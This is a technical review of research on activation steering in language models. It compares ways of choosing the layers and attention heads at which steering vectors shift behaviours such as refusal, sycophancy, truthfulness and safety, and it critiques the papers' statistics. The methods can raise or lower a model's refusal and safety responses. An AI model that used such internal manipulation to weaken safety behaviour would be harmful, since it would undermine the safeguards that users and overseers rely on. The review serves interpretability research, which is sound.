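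In a few cases, fixed-layer steering had the opposite of the intended effect on average. With Qwen, mean steerability was negative for narcissism when the system message supported the target, and for openness when the user message opposed it. Steering at the predicted layers made both averages positive. For narcissism, it is unclear which direction is desirable. The target in the list of behaviours is a lack of narcissism, but the target answer in the sample question is agreement with "I should be entitled to any accolades which I deserve".

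### Longer answers

Most of the tests are multiple-choice, and changing which letter a model picks is much easier than changing what it writes. Gadgil and colleagues therefore also used two datasets with longer answers. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, and PKU-SafeRLHF, from which they sampled 1,000 prompts, pairs safer and less safe responses to the same request. For these datasets, they calculated steerability from the total log-probability of the good response minus that of the bad one. Long responses can produce much larger values than single letters, so these scores aren't comparable with the multiple-choice ones.

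Safety in Llama is the clearest case of a poor fixed layer. At that layer, mean steerability was −0.045 with CAA and −0.059 with L2S. Both confidence intervals include zero, so steering probably had no average effect. At the predicted layers, the means rose to 0.857 and 0.328. With L2S, however, the share of prompts with a positive slope rose only from 43.6% to 47.3%, so the positive average came from a minority of prompts.

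In Qwen, where fixed-layer steering for safety already worked, predicting the layer raised the CAA score from 5.044 to 5.982. The results for truthfulness are less clear. With L2S, predicting the layer raised the score from 0.886 to 3.175 in Llama but lowered it from 2.722 to 2.575 in Qwen, a difference within the margin of error. With CAA, the paper lists the same scores for both models, 0.715 for the fixed layer and 0.830 for the predicted one, which looks like a copying mistake. The Qwen figures are more likely to be wrong, because Qwen's fixed-layer scores with the four added instructions were all between 1.09 and 1.39.

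Gadgil and colleagues also had the models write their own answers and asked GPT-5.5 to rate them for fluency, repetition and coherence. Every average rating was above 4.5 out of 5, with or without steering. They didn't report whether steering made the answers more truthful or safer.

### A larger model

The gain was far bigger in Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 64 layers. CAA at a fixed layer hardly worked on the multiple-choice tests. Gadgil and colleagues measured a mean steerability of 0.229, and only 52.4% of prompts had a positive slope. Predicting the layer raised these figures to 0.985 and 78.2%.

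However, L2S scored 0.873 at a fixed layer, and predicting the layer added only 0.109, bringing it to 0.982. That was no better than CAA with a predicted layer. In this model, adapting the layer and adapting the vector seem to substitute for each other, whereas in the two smaller models their benefits largely added up. A developer who already predicts a vector for each prompt would gain little from predicting the layer as well.

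Predicted layers also helped on longer answers in Qwen3-32B. With CAA, the truthfulness score rose from 0.340 to 1.968 and the safety score from 0.195 to 0.814. The gains with L2S were again small.

### How much comes from the expected answer

A prompt's best layer may depend largely on whether the target answer is "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues had already found that a steering vector can work much better for one answer than for the other. If steering towards "Yes" works better at some layers and steering towards "No" works better at others, using one fixed layer for each answer could give most of the benefit of choosing a layer for every prompt.

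Nelwan and Wicaksono tested this while steering at three layers at once. There are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32, and they tried them all on every prompt. They then compared four ways of choosing:

- one fixed set of three layers for each trait;
- two fixed sets, with a simple classifier that predicts the target answer from the prompt embedding and selects one of them;
- a separate ranking of layers for each prompt, predicted from the embedding as in *Where to Steer*;
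- the best set for each prompt, which is an oracle choice.

The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the target answer rose, averaged over the six traits. It leaves out prompts where that probability was already at least 99%.

| Choice of layers | Llama 3 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two fixed sets, selected by predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
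| Predicted ranking for each prompt | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Best set for each prompt | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Two fixed sets closed about 66% of the gap between one fixed set and the oracle in Llama, and 84% in Aya. Ranking the layers for each prompt did no better than two fixed sets in Llama. In Aya it did worse than two sets and slightly worse than one. The Aya figures are less certain because only 8 to 32 prompts per trait had room to improve.

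Finding the two fixed sets by trying every combination took 155 times as many runs as training the predictor. When Nelwan and Wicaksono gave both methods the same budget, two fixed sets still won all 12 comparisons in Aya but lost 8 of 12 in Llama.

They also steered prompts with the best layers of other prompts. For a trait about wanting to have a large impact on the world, a prompt's own best layers raised the target probability by 33.0 points in Llama. Layers borrowed from a prompt with the same target answer raised it by 30.0 points, and layers from a prompt with the opposite answer raised it by 13.0. For every trait in both models, a prompt's own layers did better than layers borrowed from prompts with the same target answer, by 1.8 to 9.8 points. A prompt's own layers were the best of all 4,960 sets for that prompt, so borrowed layers couldn't do better and only the size of the difference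 is informative.

This probably helps explain the results in *Where to Steer* too. Eight of its 13 behaviours have only "Yes" and "No" as answers, and it is easy to tell from an embedding which one is the target. Nelwan and Wicaksono's classifier was wrong in just 3.4% of tests. But they used different models and a different measure, and they didn't rerun the original method. The direct test would be to give Gadgil and colleagues' fixed-layer baseline two layers, one for each target answer, and see how much of the predictor's advantage remains.

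Yes/no answers are also an imperfect sign of behaviour. Nelwan and Wicaksono found cases where a steered model gave the answer that matched the trait, then denied holding any such belief when asked to explain.

### One behaviour at a time

Gadgil and colleagues always steered towards a single behaviour, and they leave open whether the method works for several at once. Two behaviours could need different layers on the same prompt, and their steering vectors could interfere with each other.

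Every new behaviour needs its own labels and predictor. Collecting the data for CAA took about 7 hours per behaviour for Llama and 11 for Qwen on one graphics card. Training the predictor took under a second, and using it added 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per prompt. Gadgil and colleagues don't count data collection as extra computation, because their fixed-layer baseline relied on the same sweep. But choosing a fixed layer can take a much smaller sweep. Hundia and colleagues used 50 validation questions, whereas training the predictor requires the best layer for each of several hundred prompts.

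A predictor may not need retraining for every new trait. When Nelwan and Wicaksono trained theirs on five traits and tested it on the sixth, in Llama it typically kept 88% of its effect. The steering vector still had to come from the new trait, and all six traits used the same yes/no format.

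## Predicting the steering layer from the concept

Choosing a steering layer for each concept, using measurements made before any steering, takes less work than choosing one for each prompt. This gives up some of the gain that *Where to Steer* measured, but it is still worthwhile if the chosen layer works better than the one picked by a fixed rule such as "steer in the middle".

Billa tested one score for ranking layers, and Hundia and colleagues tested another. Both scores pick out layers where steering works, but neither paper shows much advantage over a well-chosen fixed layer.

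### The logit lens

After the last layer, a transformer normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every depth, so one can apply these two operations to an earlier layer's output and skip the layers in between. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in 2020. It shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

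Billa turns the logit lens into an accuracy score. For $N$ prompts about one concept, each with a single right next token $t_i$, the score at layer $\ell$ is

$$A_{lin}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v \left(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\right)_v = t_i\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the top-scoring token is the right one and 0 otherwise, so a score of 0.4 means 40% of the prompts already give the right answer at that layer. Calculating the score needs no training and adds about 10% to the compute used to run the prompts.

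The full linear accessibility profile has two more measurements. One is $A_{mlp}$, the accuracy after a small trained network has corrected the layer's vector. The other is how much a small random disturbance at the layer grows by the time it reaches the output. Billa uses the two accuracies to distinguish three regimes:

- If $A_{mlp}$ is low, the layer doesn't yet represent the answer, and no steering method should work there.
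- If $A_{mlp}$ is high but $A_{lin}$ is low, the information is present in a form that the output step can't use. The usual averaged-difference vector should fail, though more complex methods might work.
- If $A_{lin}$ is high, the usual vector should work.

The reason to expect this is easiest to see at the end of the model. Write $C$ for the output step (normalising, then multiplying by $W_U$). Adding a steering vector $d$ to the activation $h$ gives approximately

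$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

so steering raises the probability of "Paris" if $C(d)$ gives "Paris" a high score. Across concepts in three models, the target token's score in $C(d)$ had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the effect of steering. The approximation is much weaker in the middle of the model, where many layers still have to transform $d$ before it reaches the output. It explains why late layers are good places to push the model towards a particular word, but it doesn't rule out steering earlier.

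### Where the middle layer has no effect

Billa tested the score mainly on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, numbered from 0. The prompts came from five families: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as days of the week, word transformations ("The opposite of hot is") and analogies. For each family, Billa picked one target answer, such as "Spanish" for geography, and built a vector from the difference between prompts with that answer and the other prompts. Adding the vector to those other prompts should make the target more likely.

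Steering at layer 13, the middle layer, raised the target's probability by 0.6 percentage points for arithmetic and had no measurable effect for the other four families. Steering at the layer with the highest $A_{lin}$ raised it by 16 to 39 points for every family except geography. For all five families, $A_{lin}$ was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply from about layer 18.

Billa puts all five families in the second regime at the middle layer, where the information is present but unusable. That fits the results for sequences, geography and arithmetic, where the trained network recovered more than half of the answers by layer 11. For word transformations and analogies, it didn't recover half until layers 19 and 20, so the middle layer may not have contained the answer yet.

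The "London" to "Paris" test fits the same pattern. Steering at the middle layer failed in both models, and $A_{lin}$ was zero there. $A_{lin}$ was above zero at the later layers where steering worked, layer 22 in Gemma and layer 13 of 16 in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. With steering at layer 22, Gemma continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

Billa attributes the middle layer's success with refusal to the almost perfect separation there between activations for harmful and harmless requests. This separability is a different measurement from $A_{lin}$, which needs a single correct token. The explanation is also doubtful, because trained probes could separate the factual concepts in Gemma at every layer, including layers where steering failed.

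### How much of the score is depth

Across Gemma's layers, $A_{lin}$ had a strong correlation with the effect of steering. Both rise with depth, however, so Billa also calculated the correlation after controlling for the layer number:

| Prompt family | Correlation across layers | After controlling for depth |
|---|---|---|
| Word transformations | +0.871 | +0.809 |
| Sequences | +0.814 | +0.869 |
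| Arithmetic | +0.719 | +0.688 |
| Analogies | +0.866 | +0.647 |
| Geography | +0.758 | +0.372 |
| All five pooled | +0.777 | +0.507 |

The pooled correlation remains clearly significant, but the one for geography does not (p = 0.067). The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses ranks and the second raw values. The control also assumes that scores change linearly with depth, but $A_{lin}$ stays at zero for more than half of the model and then jumps. Some of the remaining correlation may therefore come from the contrast between early and late layers, which a fixed position rule could capture without any score.

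Billa's comparison with such a rule suggests that this matters. The table shows how much the target's probability rises when steering at the best of the 26 layers, at the layer with the highest $A_{lin}$, and at layer 24, the second-to-last.

| Prompt family | Best layer | Highest $A_{lin}$ | Always layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Word transformations | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
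| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 |

Always steering at layer 24 does as well as choosing the layer with the highest score for three families, and one or two percentage points worse for the other two. The score's success on geography also depends on a depth rule that excludes the final layer from this comparison. Without it, the highest score for geography is at layer 25, where steering achieves 0.1% of the best possible effect.

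The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. For sequences at layer 24, Billa reports a gain of 0.350 in this comparison and 0.157 in the one with the middle layer. Some vectors also come from very few examples, with three prompts containing the target answer for analogies and four for word transformations. Billa warns that fewer than ten examples may not give a clean direction.

The tuned lens decodes the middle layers more accurately by adding a learned correction for each layer before the output step, but it made layer selection worse. It found the best layer for geography, but steering at the layers it chose for analogies and arithmetic achieved only 8% and −2% of the best effect. Billa attributes this to the steering vector going through the model's own output step without the learned correction, which makes the uncorrected lens the better match.

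### Which concepts respond to steering

The score may be more useful for deciding whether to steer a concept at all. To test this, Billa built families with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia" and "metal" or "wood", using matching templates and groups of similar size. Across up to 24 of these families, a concept's highest $A_{lin}$ correlated with its largest steering effect at +0.86 to +0.91 in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In Gemma, for example, the continent family had a peak score of 0.41 and a gain of 20 percentage points, while the "ancient" or "modern" family scored zero and had no gain.

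Many families resemble the second example, and these easy cases strengthen the correlation. When Billa kept only families with a peak score above 0.1, the correlation fell to +0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and +0.52 in Gemma, but stayed between +0.84 and +0.93 in the other three models. Each correlation was calculated from only 9 to 14 families. The score is therefore good at identifying concepts that won't respond, but in some models it only roughly ranks the ones that might.

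The result also depends on the matched design. Across the five original families, the correlation was +0.18 and not significant (p = 0.54). Billa attributes this to differences in the number of answers, the size of the groups and the format of the prompts. That is plausible, but someone choosing among real concepts will face the same differences, so they can't rely on the higher correlations from the matched design.

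A high score can also be misleading for a single concept. The concept "even or odd" had a peak $A_{lin}$ of 0.27 in Gemma, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.6 points. When the steering vector was passed through the output step, "odd" ranked below more than 13,000 other tokens. Checking this ranking as well as $A_{lin}$ would have revealed the problem before steering.

$A_{lin}$ scores carry over between models. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a correlation of +0.85 with steering effects in Llama 8B, so a developer could screen concepts on the small model first.

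### Separation along the steering vector

Sycophancy and similar behaviours have no single correct token, so $A_{lin}$ can't rank layers for them. Hundia and colleagues instead use the discriminability index $d'$, which measures how cleanly the training examples separate along the steering vector. Joschka Braun and colleagues had used $d'$ to predict how well whole datasets respond to steering at one fixed layer.

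To calculate it at one layer, let $\mu$ be the midpoint between the average activation with the behaviour and the average without it, and let $v$ be the steering vector. Each training activation $a$ has a position along the vector:

$$\kappa_a = 2\,\frac{(a - \mu)\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

The average position is +1 for examples with the behaviour ($\kappa^+$) and −1 for those without it ($\kappa^-$). The index divides the distance between the averages by the typical spread within the groups:

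$$d' = \frac{|\mathrm{mean}(\kappa^+) - \mathrm{mean}(\kappa^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{var}(\kappa^+) + \mathrm{var}(\kappa^-)\right)}}$$

With this scaling, the numerator is always 2, so $d'$ depends only on the spread. A spread of 0.65 gives a $d'$ of about 3.1. The calculation reuses the activations used to compute the steering vector, so it needs no further runs of the model.

Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviours in three models, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. They compared three ways of choosing a layer on multiple-choice questions. Each run tested one layer at one of five strengths on all the validation questions.

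| Layers tried | Steered runs | Median share of the best layer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Highest $d'$ | 5 | 83% |
| Three highest $d'$ | 15 | 97% |
| All 22 layers in the sweep | 110 | 100% |

In 5 of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the layer with the highest $d'$ recovered less than two-thirds of the available gain, which the medians don't show. For hallucination in Llama, steering at that layer raised the share of answers matching the target from 36% to 48%, while the best layer reached 80%. For sycophancy in Llama, it lowered the share from 86% to 82%. Each test set had only 50 questions, so a difference of two or four percentage points is one or two answers.

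The experiments did not compare the search based on $d'$ with a fixed layer. The best layers in Llama and Qwen were nearly all between 11 and 18, so always steering at layer 14, or trying three evenly spaced layers in that range, might have done about as well. The results therefore show that a full sweep is usually unnecessary, but not that a shorter search works because of $d'$.

### From multiple choice to written answers

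Choosing the layer by $d'$ also worked for written answers, though the results depended on how Hundia and colleagues built the steering vector. To build it, they instructed each model to show a behaviour or its opposite and recorded activations at one of three places. They had GPT-4o-mini score the steered responses and discarded settings that made more than a few responses incoherent.

| Activations used for the vector | Gain recovered, highest $d'$ | Gain recovered, three highest |
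|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Last response token | 33% | 90% |

Vectors from the last prompt token had much higher $d'$ than those averaged over the response, but $d'$ was less reliable for choosing their layers. The measure seems useful for comparing layers once the type of vector is chosen, but a poor guide to which type is better. For vectors from the last response token, the layers with the highest $d'$ for three behaviours in Qwen were between 24 and 30, while the best layers for steering were between 14 and 18.

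Hundia and colleagues also used an output's position $\kappa$ to judge whether steering had succeeded on that prompt. For multiple-choice answers, this was nearly always right for three behaviours and close to chance for survival instinct and sycophancy. For written answers, it was unreliable. Averaging over examples gave a usable layer for the behaviour even where the same geometry could not reliably show whether steering had worked on a single prompt.

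*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* tested a related score on written answers in larger models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. A layer's score is the average cosine similarity between the activation differences from individual pairs of prompts, so it is high when those differences point in similar directions. An automated search chose a layer and a strength for each of 20 concepts. When the search was restricted to the 15 highest-scoring layers, it needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to come within 5% of the best result.

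The restriction noticeably hurt steering in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale. The baseline was a search over all layers, so part of the saving may come from searching fewer layers. A search over only the middle 15 would have been harder to beat.

### How far the best layer moves

The usefulness of any such score depends on how much the best layer varies. The table lists all the best layers from *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, with the percentage of cases in which steering moved the model away from the target even at that layer.

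| Behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Less sycophancy | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Less toxicity | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusal | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

The best layers in the table range from about a quarter to about three-quarters of the way through the model, and a middle-layer rule would miss the listed best layer for refusal in Mistral by eight layers. But each entry is the best of only three layers, and the three differed between behaviours. In Mistral, the candidates were layers 8, 10 and 12 for refusal and 19, 20 and 21 for sycophancy, so the best layers for the two behaviours had to be at least seven apart. The results are also for a modified steering vector, which keeps only the part of the usual vector that lies along directions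 where the model's behaviour is least sensitive to small changes. A layer where 71% of inputs move the wrong way is not a good place to steer, even if it is the best of the three tested.

A sweep over all layers found much less variation. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used ordinary contrastive activation addition for seven behaviours in four models, including versions of the same three. Raj first tried every layer, then tested a range of strengths at the nine layers around the best one. In Mistral, layer 13 was best for both refusal and sycophancy.

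| Model | Layers chosen for the seven behaviours | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 |

In the three 32-layer models, layer 13 was chosen for 15 of the 21 combinations of model and behaviour. In Qwen, layer 18 was chosen for five of the seven behaviours. Raj recommends selecting a layer for each behaviour, but the ranges are so narrow that a single layer per model would probably work almost as well. Using the same relative depth for all models would be riskier, because Qwen's best layers were clearly later than the others'.

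The best layers are similarly concentrated in the larger Gemma model. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, the best layers for 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B ranged from 28 to 49. For 16 of the concepts, the best layer was between 28 and 34, including eight at layer 30, about halfway through the model. The outliers included layer 49 for a professional tone and layer 42 for hallucination. The best way of building the vector also differed between concepts, so the concept may not explain all of the variation in the best layer.

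Steering several neighbouring layers at once may make the exact choice of layer less important. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a block of five layers because the causal effect was spread over adjacent layers.

These mid-depth results seem to conflict with Billa's finding that steering works only in late layers. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steered 14 models towards using analogies, suggests why both could be right. The best layers were consistently near the depth at which the steering vector stops changing quickly from one layer to the next. The paper's interpretation is that, at this depth, the model has computed the concept but hasn't yet selected particular words. Billa's targets were particular words, which steering in a late layer can produce directly. Refusal or sycophancy affects a whole response, so the model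 probably needs more layers after the intervention to turn the change into suitable wording. A developer may therefore need one default depth for facts and another for behaviours, even within the same model.

A layer chosen on multiple-choice questions may fail to steer written answers as intended, or may harm other abilities. When Raj applied the chosen settings to written answers, sycophancy scores moved as intended, from 2.29 out of 4 without steering to 1.35 in one direction and 2.77 in the other, but hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. Raj limited the steering strength to keep losses on three general benchmarks within three percentage points, but accuracy on GSM8K, which wasn't one of the three, fell by an average of 10 points. Raj chose the layers only by their effect on behaviour, so a different layer might have reduced accuracy less.

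## Choosing attention heads: causal measurement, probes and random choice

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and steering often works at several of them. It also has 1,024 attention heads, most of which may contribute little to a given behaviour, so a few heads picked at random seem more likely to be wrong than a layer picked at random. Analysis should therefore matter more for choosing heads than for choosing layers. The evidence supports this for interventions that steer a small share of the heads with a simple vector, computed by averaging activations. Analysis helps less, or not at all, when the intervention steers many heads or is trained.

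### Scoring heads with contrasting prompts

The main experiment comes from Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), is for behaviours that spread over a long response, such as answering in verse, where no single token shows whether steering has worked. It ranks heads as follows:

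1. Write pairs of nearly identical prompts that lead to different behaviour. For verse, the model receives the same question with the instruction "Respond in prose" or "Respond in verse". For refusal, one pair asks how to plant a flower or a bomb. For sycophancy, the user loves or hates a haiku and asks for a critique.
2. Record the model's response to each prompt.
3. Run the original prompt (prose, say) again, but replace one head's output with its output on the contrasting prompt. This kind of swap is called activation patching.
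4. Measure how probable the contrasting response has become compared with the original one.
5. Repeat for every head and all 50 pairs, then rank the heads by their scores.

The score for head $Z$ on one pair, its indirect effect, is

$$IE = \log \pi(r_{con} \mid p_{orig}, z_{orig} \leftarrow z_{con}) - \log \pi(r_{orig} \mid p_{orig}, z_{orig} \leftarrow z_{con})$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for a whole response, $p_{orig}$ is the original prompt, $r_{orig}$ and $r_{con}$ are the two responses, and the arrow marks the swap. Suppose that, without any swap, the log-probability is −210 for the poem and −90 for the prose, a difference of −120. If swapping one head changes the difference to −108 and swapping another changes it to −119, the first head ranks higher. The formula doesn't subtract the −120, but this has no effect on the ranking because it is the same for every head.

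Activation patching needs separate runs for each head. Qwen 1.5 14B has 1,600 heads, so 50 pairs require 80,000 swaps. Attribution patching replaces the swaps with a linear estimate:

$$\widehat{IE} = \nabla_z \log\frac{\pi(r_{con})}{\pi(r_{orig})} \cdot (z_{con} - z_{orig})$$

Here the gradient is with respect to the head's output, and the bracket is the actual change in that output. The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would reverse the ranking and is presumably a mistake. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all heads. These estimates often correlate strongly with the exact effects, though less so in the first and last layers.

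Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tried knockouts, which set a head's output to zero instead of swapping it. They compared these three causal rankings with two baselines, uniform random choice and the selection method from inference-time intervention (ITI), which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful. ITI trains a linear probe on each head's output at the last token and steers the heads whose probes classify new examples best, without measuring the heads' causal effect.

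### Results by model and task

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters towards refusing harmless requests, criticising the haiku and answering in verse. For each ranking, they tried steering 12 different shares of the heads, from 1% to 100%, at ten strengths. Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses, and a response counted as a success only if it got the highest mark for showing the behaviour, staying on topic and being fluent.

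The table shows the success rate averaged over all 120 settings. The steering vector is the usual difference between average activations.

| Model and task | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Probes (ITI) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, refusal | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 14B, less sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 14B, verse | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
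| OLMo 13B, refusal | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 13B, less sycophancy | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| OLMo 13B, verse | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, refusal | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, less sycophancy | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, verse | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Activation patching beat random choice in every row, and it beat probes in every row except refusal in OLMo. Attribution patching did about as well with far less computation.

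The results were more mixed with the other two ways of steering. Mean steering overwrites a head's output with a scaled average from the contrasting prompts. With this method, heads chosen by probes did much better than those chosen by activation patching on verse in Qwen (0.45 against 0.20) and SOLAR (0.33 against 0.13), and on sycophancy in SOLAR (0.61 against 0.46). Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) trains a small correction for each head. With ReFT, random heads did better than those chosen by activation patching on verse in OLMo (0.43 against 0.33) and slightly better on refusal (0.27 against 0.24).

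Across all 27 combinations of model, task and steering method, activation patching beat random choice in 24 and beat probes in 18. GCM scores a head by swapping in its output from one other prompt. Overwriting that output with an average, or adding ten times a difference to it, is a different intervention, so a head that is good for one kind may be poor for another.

Heads chosen by knockout averaged 0.26, no better than randomly chosen heads at 0.27. A head can be necessary for a behaviour even if steering that head doesn't increase the behaviour.

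Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report extremely small p-values for the overall advantage of patching, but their test treats 3,240 settings as independent observations. Many of these settings share the same prompts, vectors and ranking, so the p-values are too small.

### Steering more of the heads

An average over 120 settings is also a poor guide for a developer, who would tune the strength and use the best setting. Each entry in the table below is the highest success rate for refusal in Qwen at any of the ten strengths, taken from the rates that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues list for each setting.

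| Share of heads steered | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Probes (ITI) | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 3% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Activation patching has a large advantage when 3% of the heads (48 heads) are steered, but none at 10%. Attribution patching, which seemed as good as activation patching in the averages, does no better than random choice at 3%. Probes do worse than random choice at every percentage in the table except 100%, where all the methods steer the same heads. Each rate comes from 50 prompts, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.94 is three responses.

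Random heads did badly on average partly because they need a stronger intervention. At 10% of the heads and strength 3, heads chosen by activation patching succeeded on 86% of prompts and random heads on 30%. At strength 8, the patching-selected heads succeeded on 76% and the random heads on 94%.

For the other two tasks, choosing heads made a difference only for the smallest sets (sycophancy) or had an effect that was hard to assess (verse). For sycophancy in Qwen, steering 1% of the heads scored 0.98 with activation patching and 0.48 with random choice, but at 3% both scored 1.00. For verse, random choice scored 0.00 at 5% of the heads, 0.98 at 6% and 0.38 at 7%. These jumps suggest that each percentage used a new random set, and that one set is weak evidence of how well random choice works in general.

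Steering every head in Qwen at strength 1, without ranking them, succeeded on 94% to 100% of prompts for all three tasks. Gently steering every head also caused little loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the methods that found the smallest effective sets of heads tended to cause the largest losses. However, steering every head sometimes made responses less fluent or less relevant.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that simple behaviours may not need localisation. They expect it to matter more for finer distinctions or several behaviours at once, but they tested neither. All the rates above come from the same 50 prompt pairs per task that produced the rankings and vectors. On new datasets, the best settings succeeded on 40–80% of prompts for refusal, 20–80% for verse and 10–30% for sycophancy.

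### Depth or the particular head

GCM is concept-level analysis, so its results don't show that different inputs need different heads.

They also don't show that the particular heads matter, because the study has no baseline that chooses heads by depth alone. If most of the top-ranked heads are in the middle third of the model, a uniform random set could do worse just because about two-thirds of its heads are at other depths.

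Two baselines would help test the causal ranking. The first would pick heads at random, matching the number of selected heads in each layer. If these steered as well as the selected heads, the ranking would be useful for choosing layers but not for choosing heads within them. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which reasoning steps matter, used this control when removing heads. The second baseline would steer random heads from a fixed band of middle layers, chosen without any measurement, to test whether the causal ranking is better than a fixed position rule.

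Two studies from 2026 found that random heads were worse than selected ones, but neither controlled for depth in this way. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) steered a random half of all heads, and this also made outputs collapse about 17 times as often. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) drew its random heads from all layers of three models that handle images and text.

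*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) did control for depth, by comparing eight selected heads with eight random heads from the same band of layers. It steered Llama 3.1 8B towards correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and scored each head by how far its steering vector would shift the first token of the answer towards tokens that usually precede correct answers. Steering the eight highest-scoring heads raised accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%, while steering the random heads gave 41.1%.

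Choosing heads within the band therefore seems to matter here, although the difference is only about 20 problems. On GSM8K, where the gains were larger, steering one head gained 10.0 points and steering eight gained 18.7. But the band the method picked for Llama was just the last layer, and correct answers usually began with "To", as in "To find the total". Steering the selected heads probably works by making "To" more likely as the first word, after which the model writes out its working. This is a much narrower task than steering the style of a whole response.

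Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, got the opposite result for steering in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They selected 100 heads with each of 12 scoring methods, then forced those heads to attend to a chosen part of the image. They compared each set with at least 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer, and no selected set steered significantly better. The random sets' scores ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, where 0 means no control over the answer. Earlier studies of such heads had compared their selections with a single random set.

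When Kadir and Sonntag instead stopped the heads from attending to the image, two of the selected sets reduced accuracy far more than any of 250 random sets did. Selecting by score had therefore identified heads that affected accuracy, but steering those heads was no more effective than steering others in the same layers. Kadir and Sonntag ran the main steering test at one very high strength, and a small trial at lower strengths suggested that some selected sets do better at those strengths. This fits the results for refusal in Qwen 14B, where choosing heads helped most when steering was weak.

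*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also found that the benefit of selecting heads depended on the test's difficulty. It disabled attention heads to stop models from being misled by text written on images. Disabling random heads from the same layers worked equally well on the easy and medium tests. Disabling the selected heads worked better only on the hard test, where it gave 28 more correct answers out of 3,166.

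### The best possible edit at a set of heads

A comparison between selected and random heads can also be unfair because of how the steering vectors are made. ITI uses the same activations to choose a head and to calculate its vector. If a probe can't separate truthful from false answers at some head, the average difference between their activations is mostly noise, and so is the vector calculated from it. Steering that head will fail even if a better vector would have worked.

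Wang and Veitch tested this on the original ITI task, using TruthfulQA and Alpaca 7B, which has 1,024 heads. Applying ITI's own vectors to the 16 heads with the most accurate probes produced clearly better answers than applying them to 16 random heads. Many of the 16 random sets they tried had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

They then trained an edit for each set of heads. If $o^l$ contains the outputs of all heads in layer $l$, and $W_h^l$ is the matrix that carries head $h$'s output into the residual stream, the edited stream is

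$$r_{edited}^{l+1} = r^{l+1} + \langle a^l, o^l \rangle \sum_h W_h^l b_h^l$$

Training sets $a^l$ and $b_h^l$. The vector $b_h^l$ is the direction added through head $h$, and it must be zero for every head outside the chosen set. The product $\langle a^l, o^l \rangle$ sets the strength, which can vary with the input, whereas ITI uses a fixed strength.

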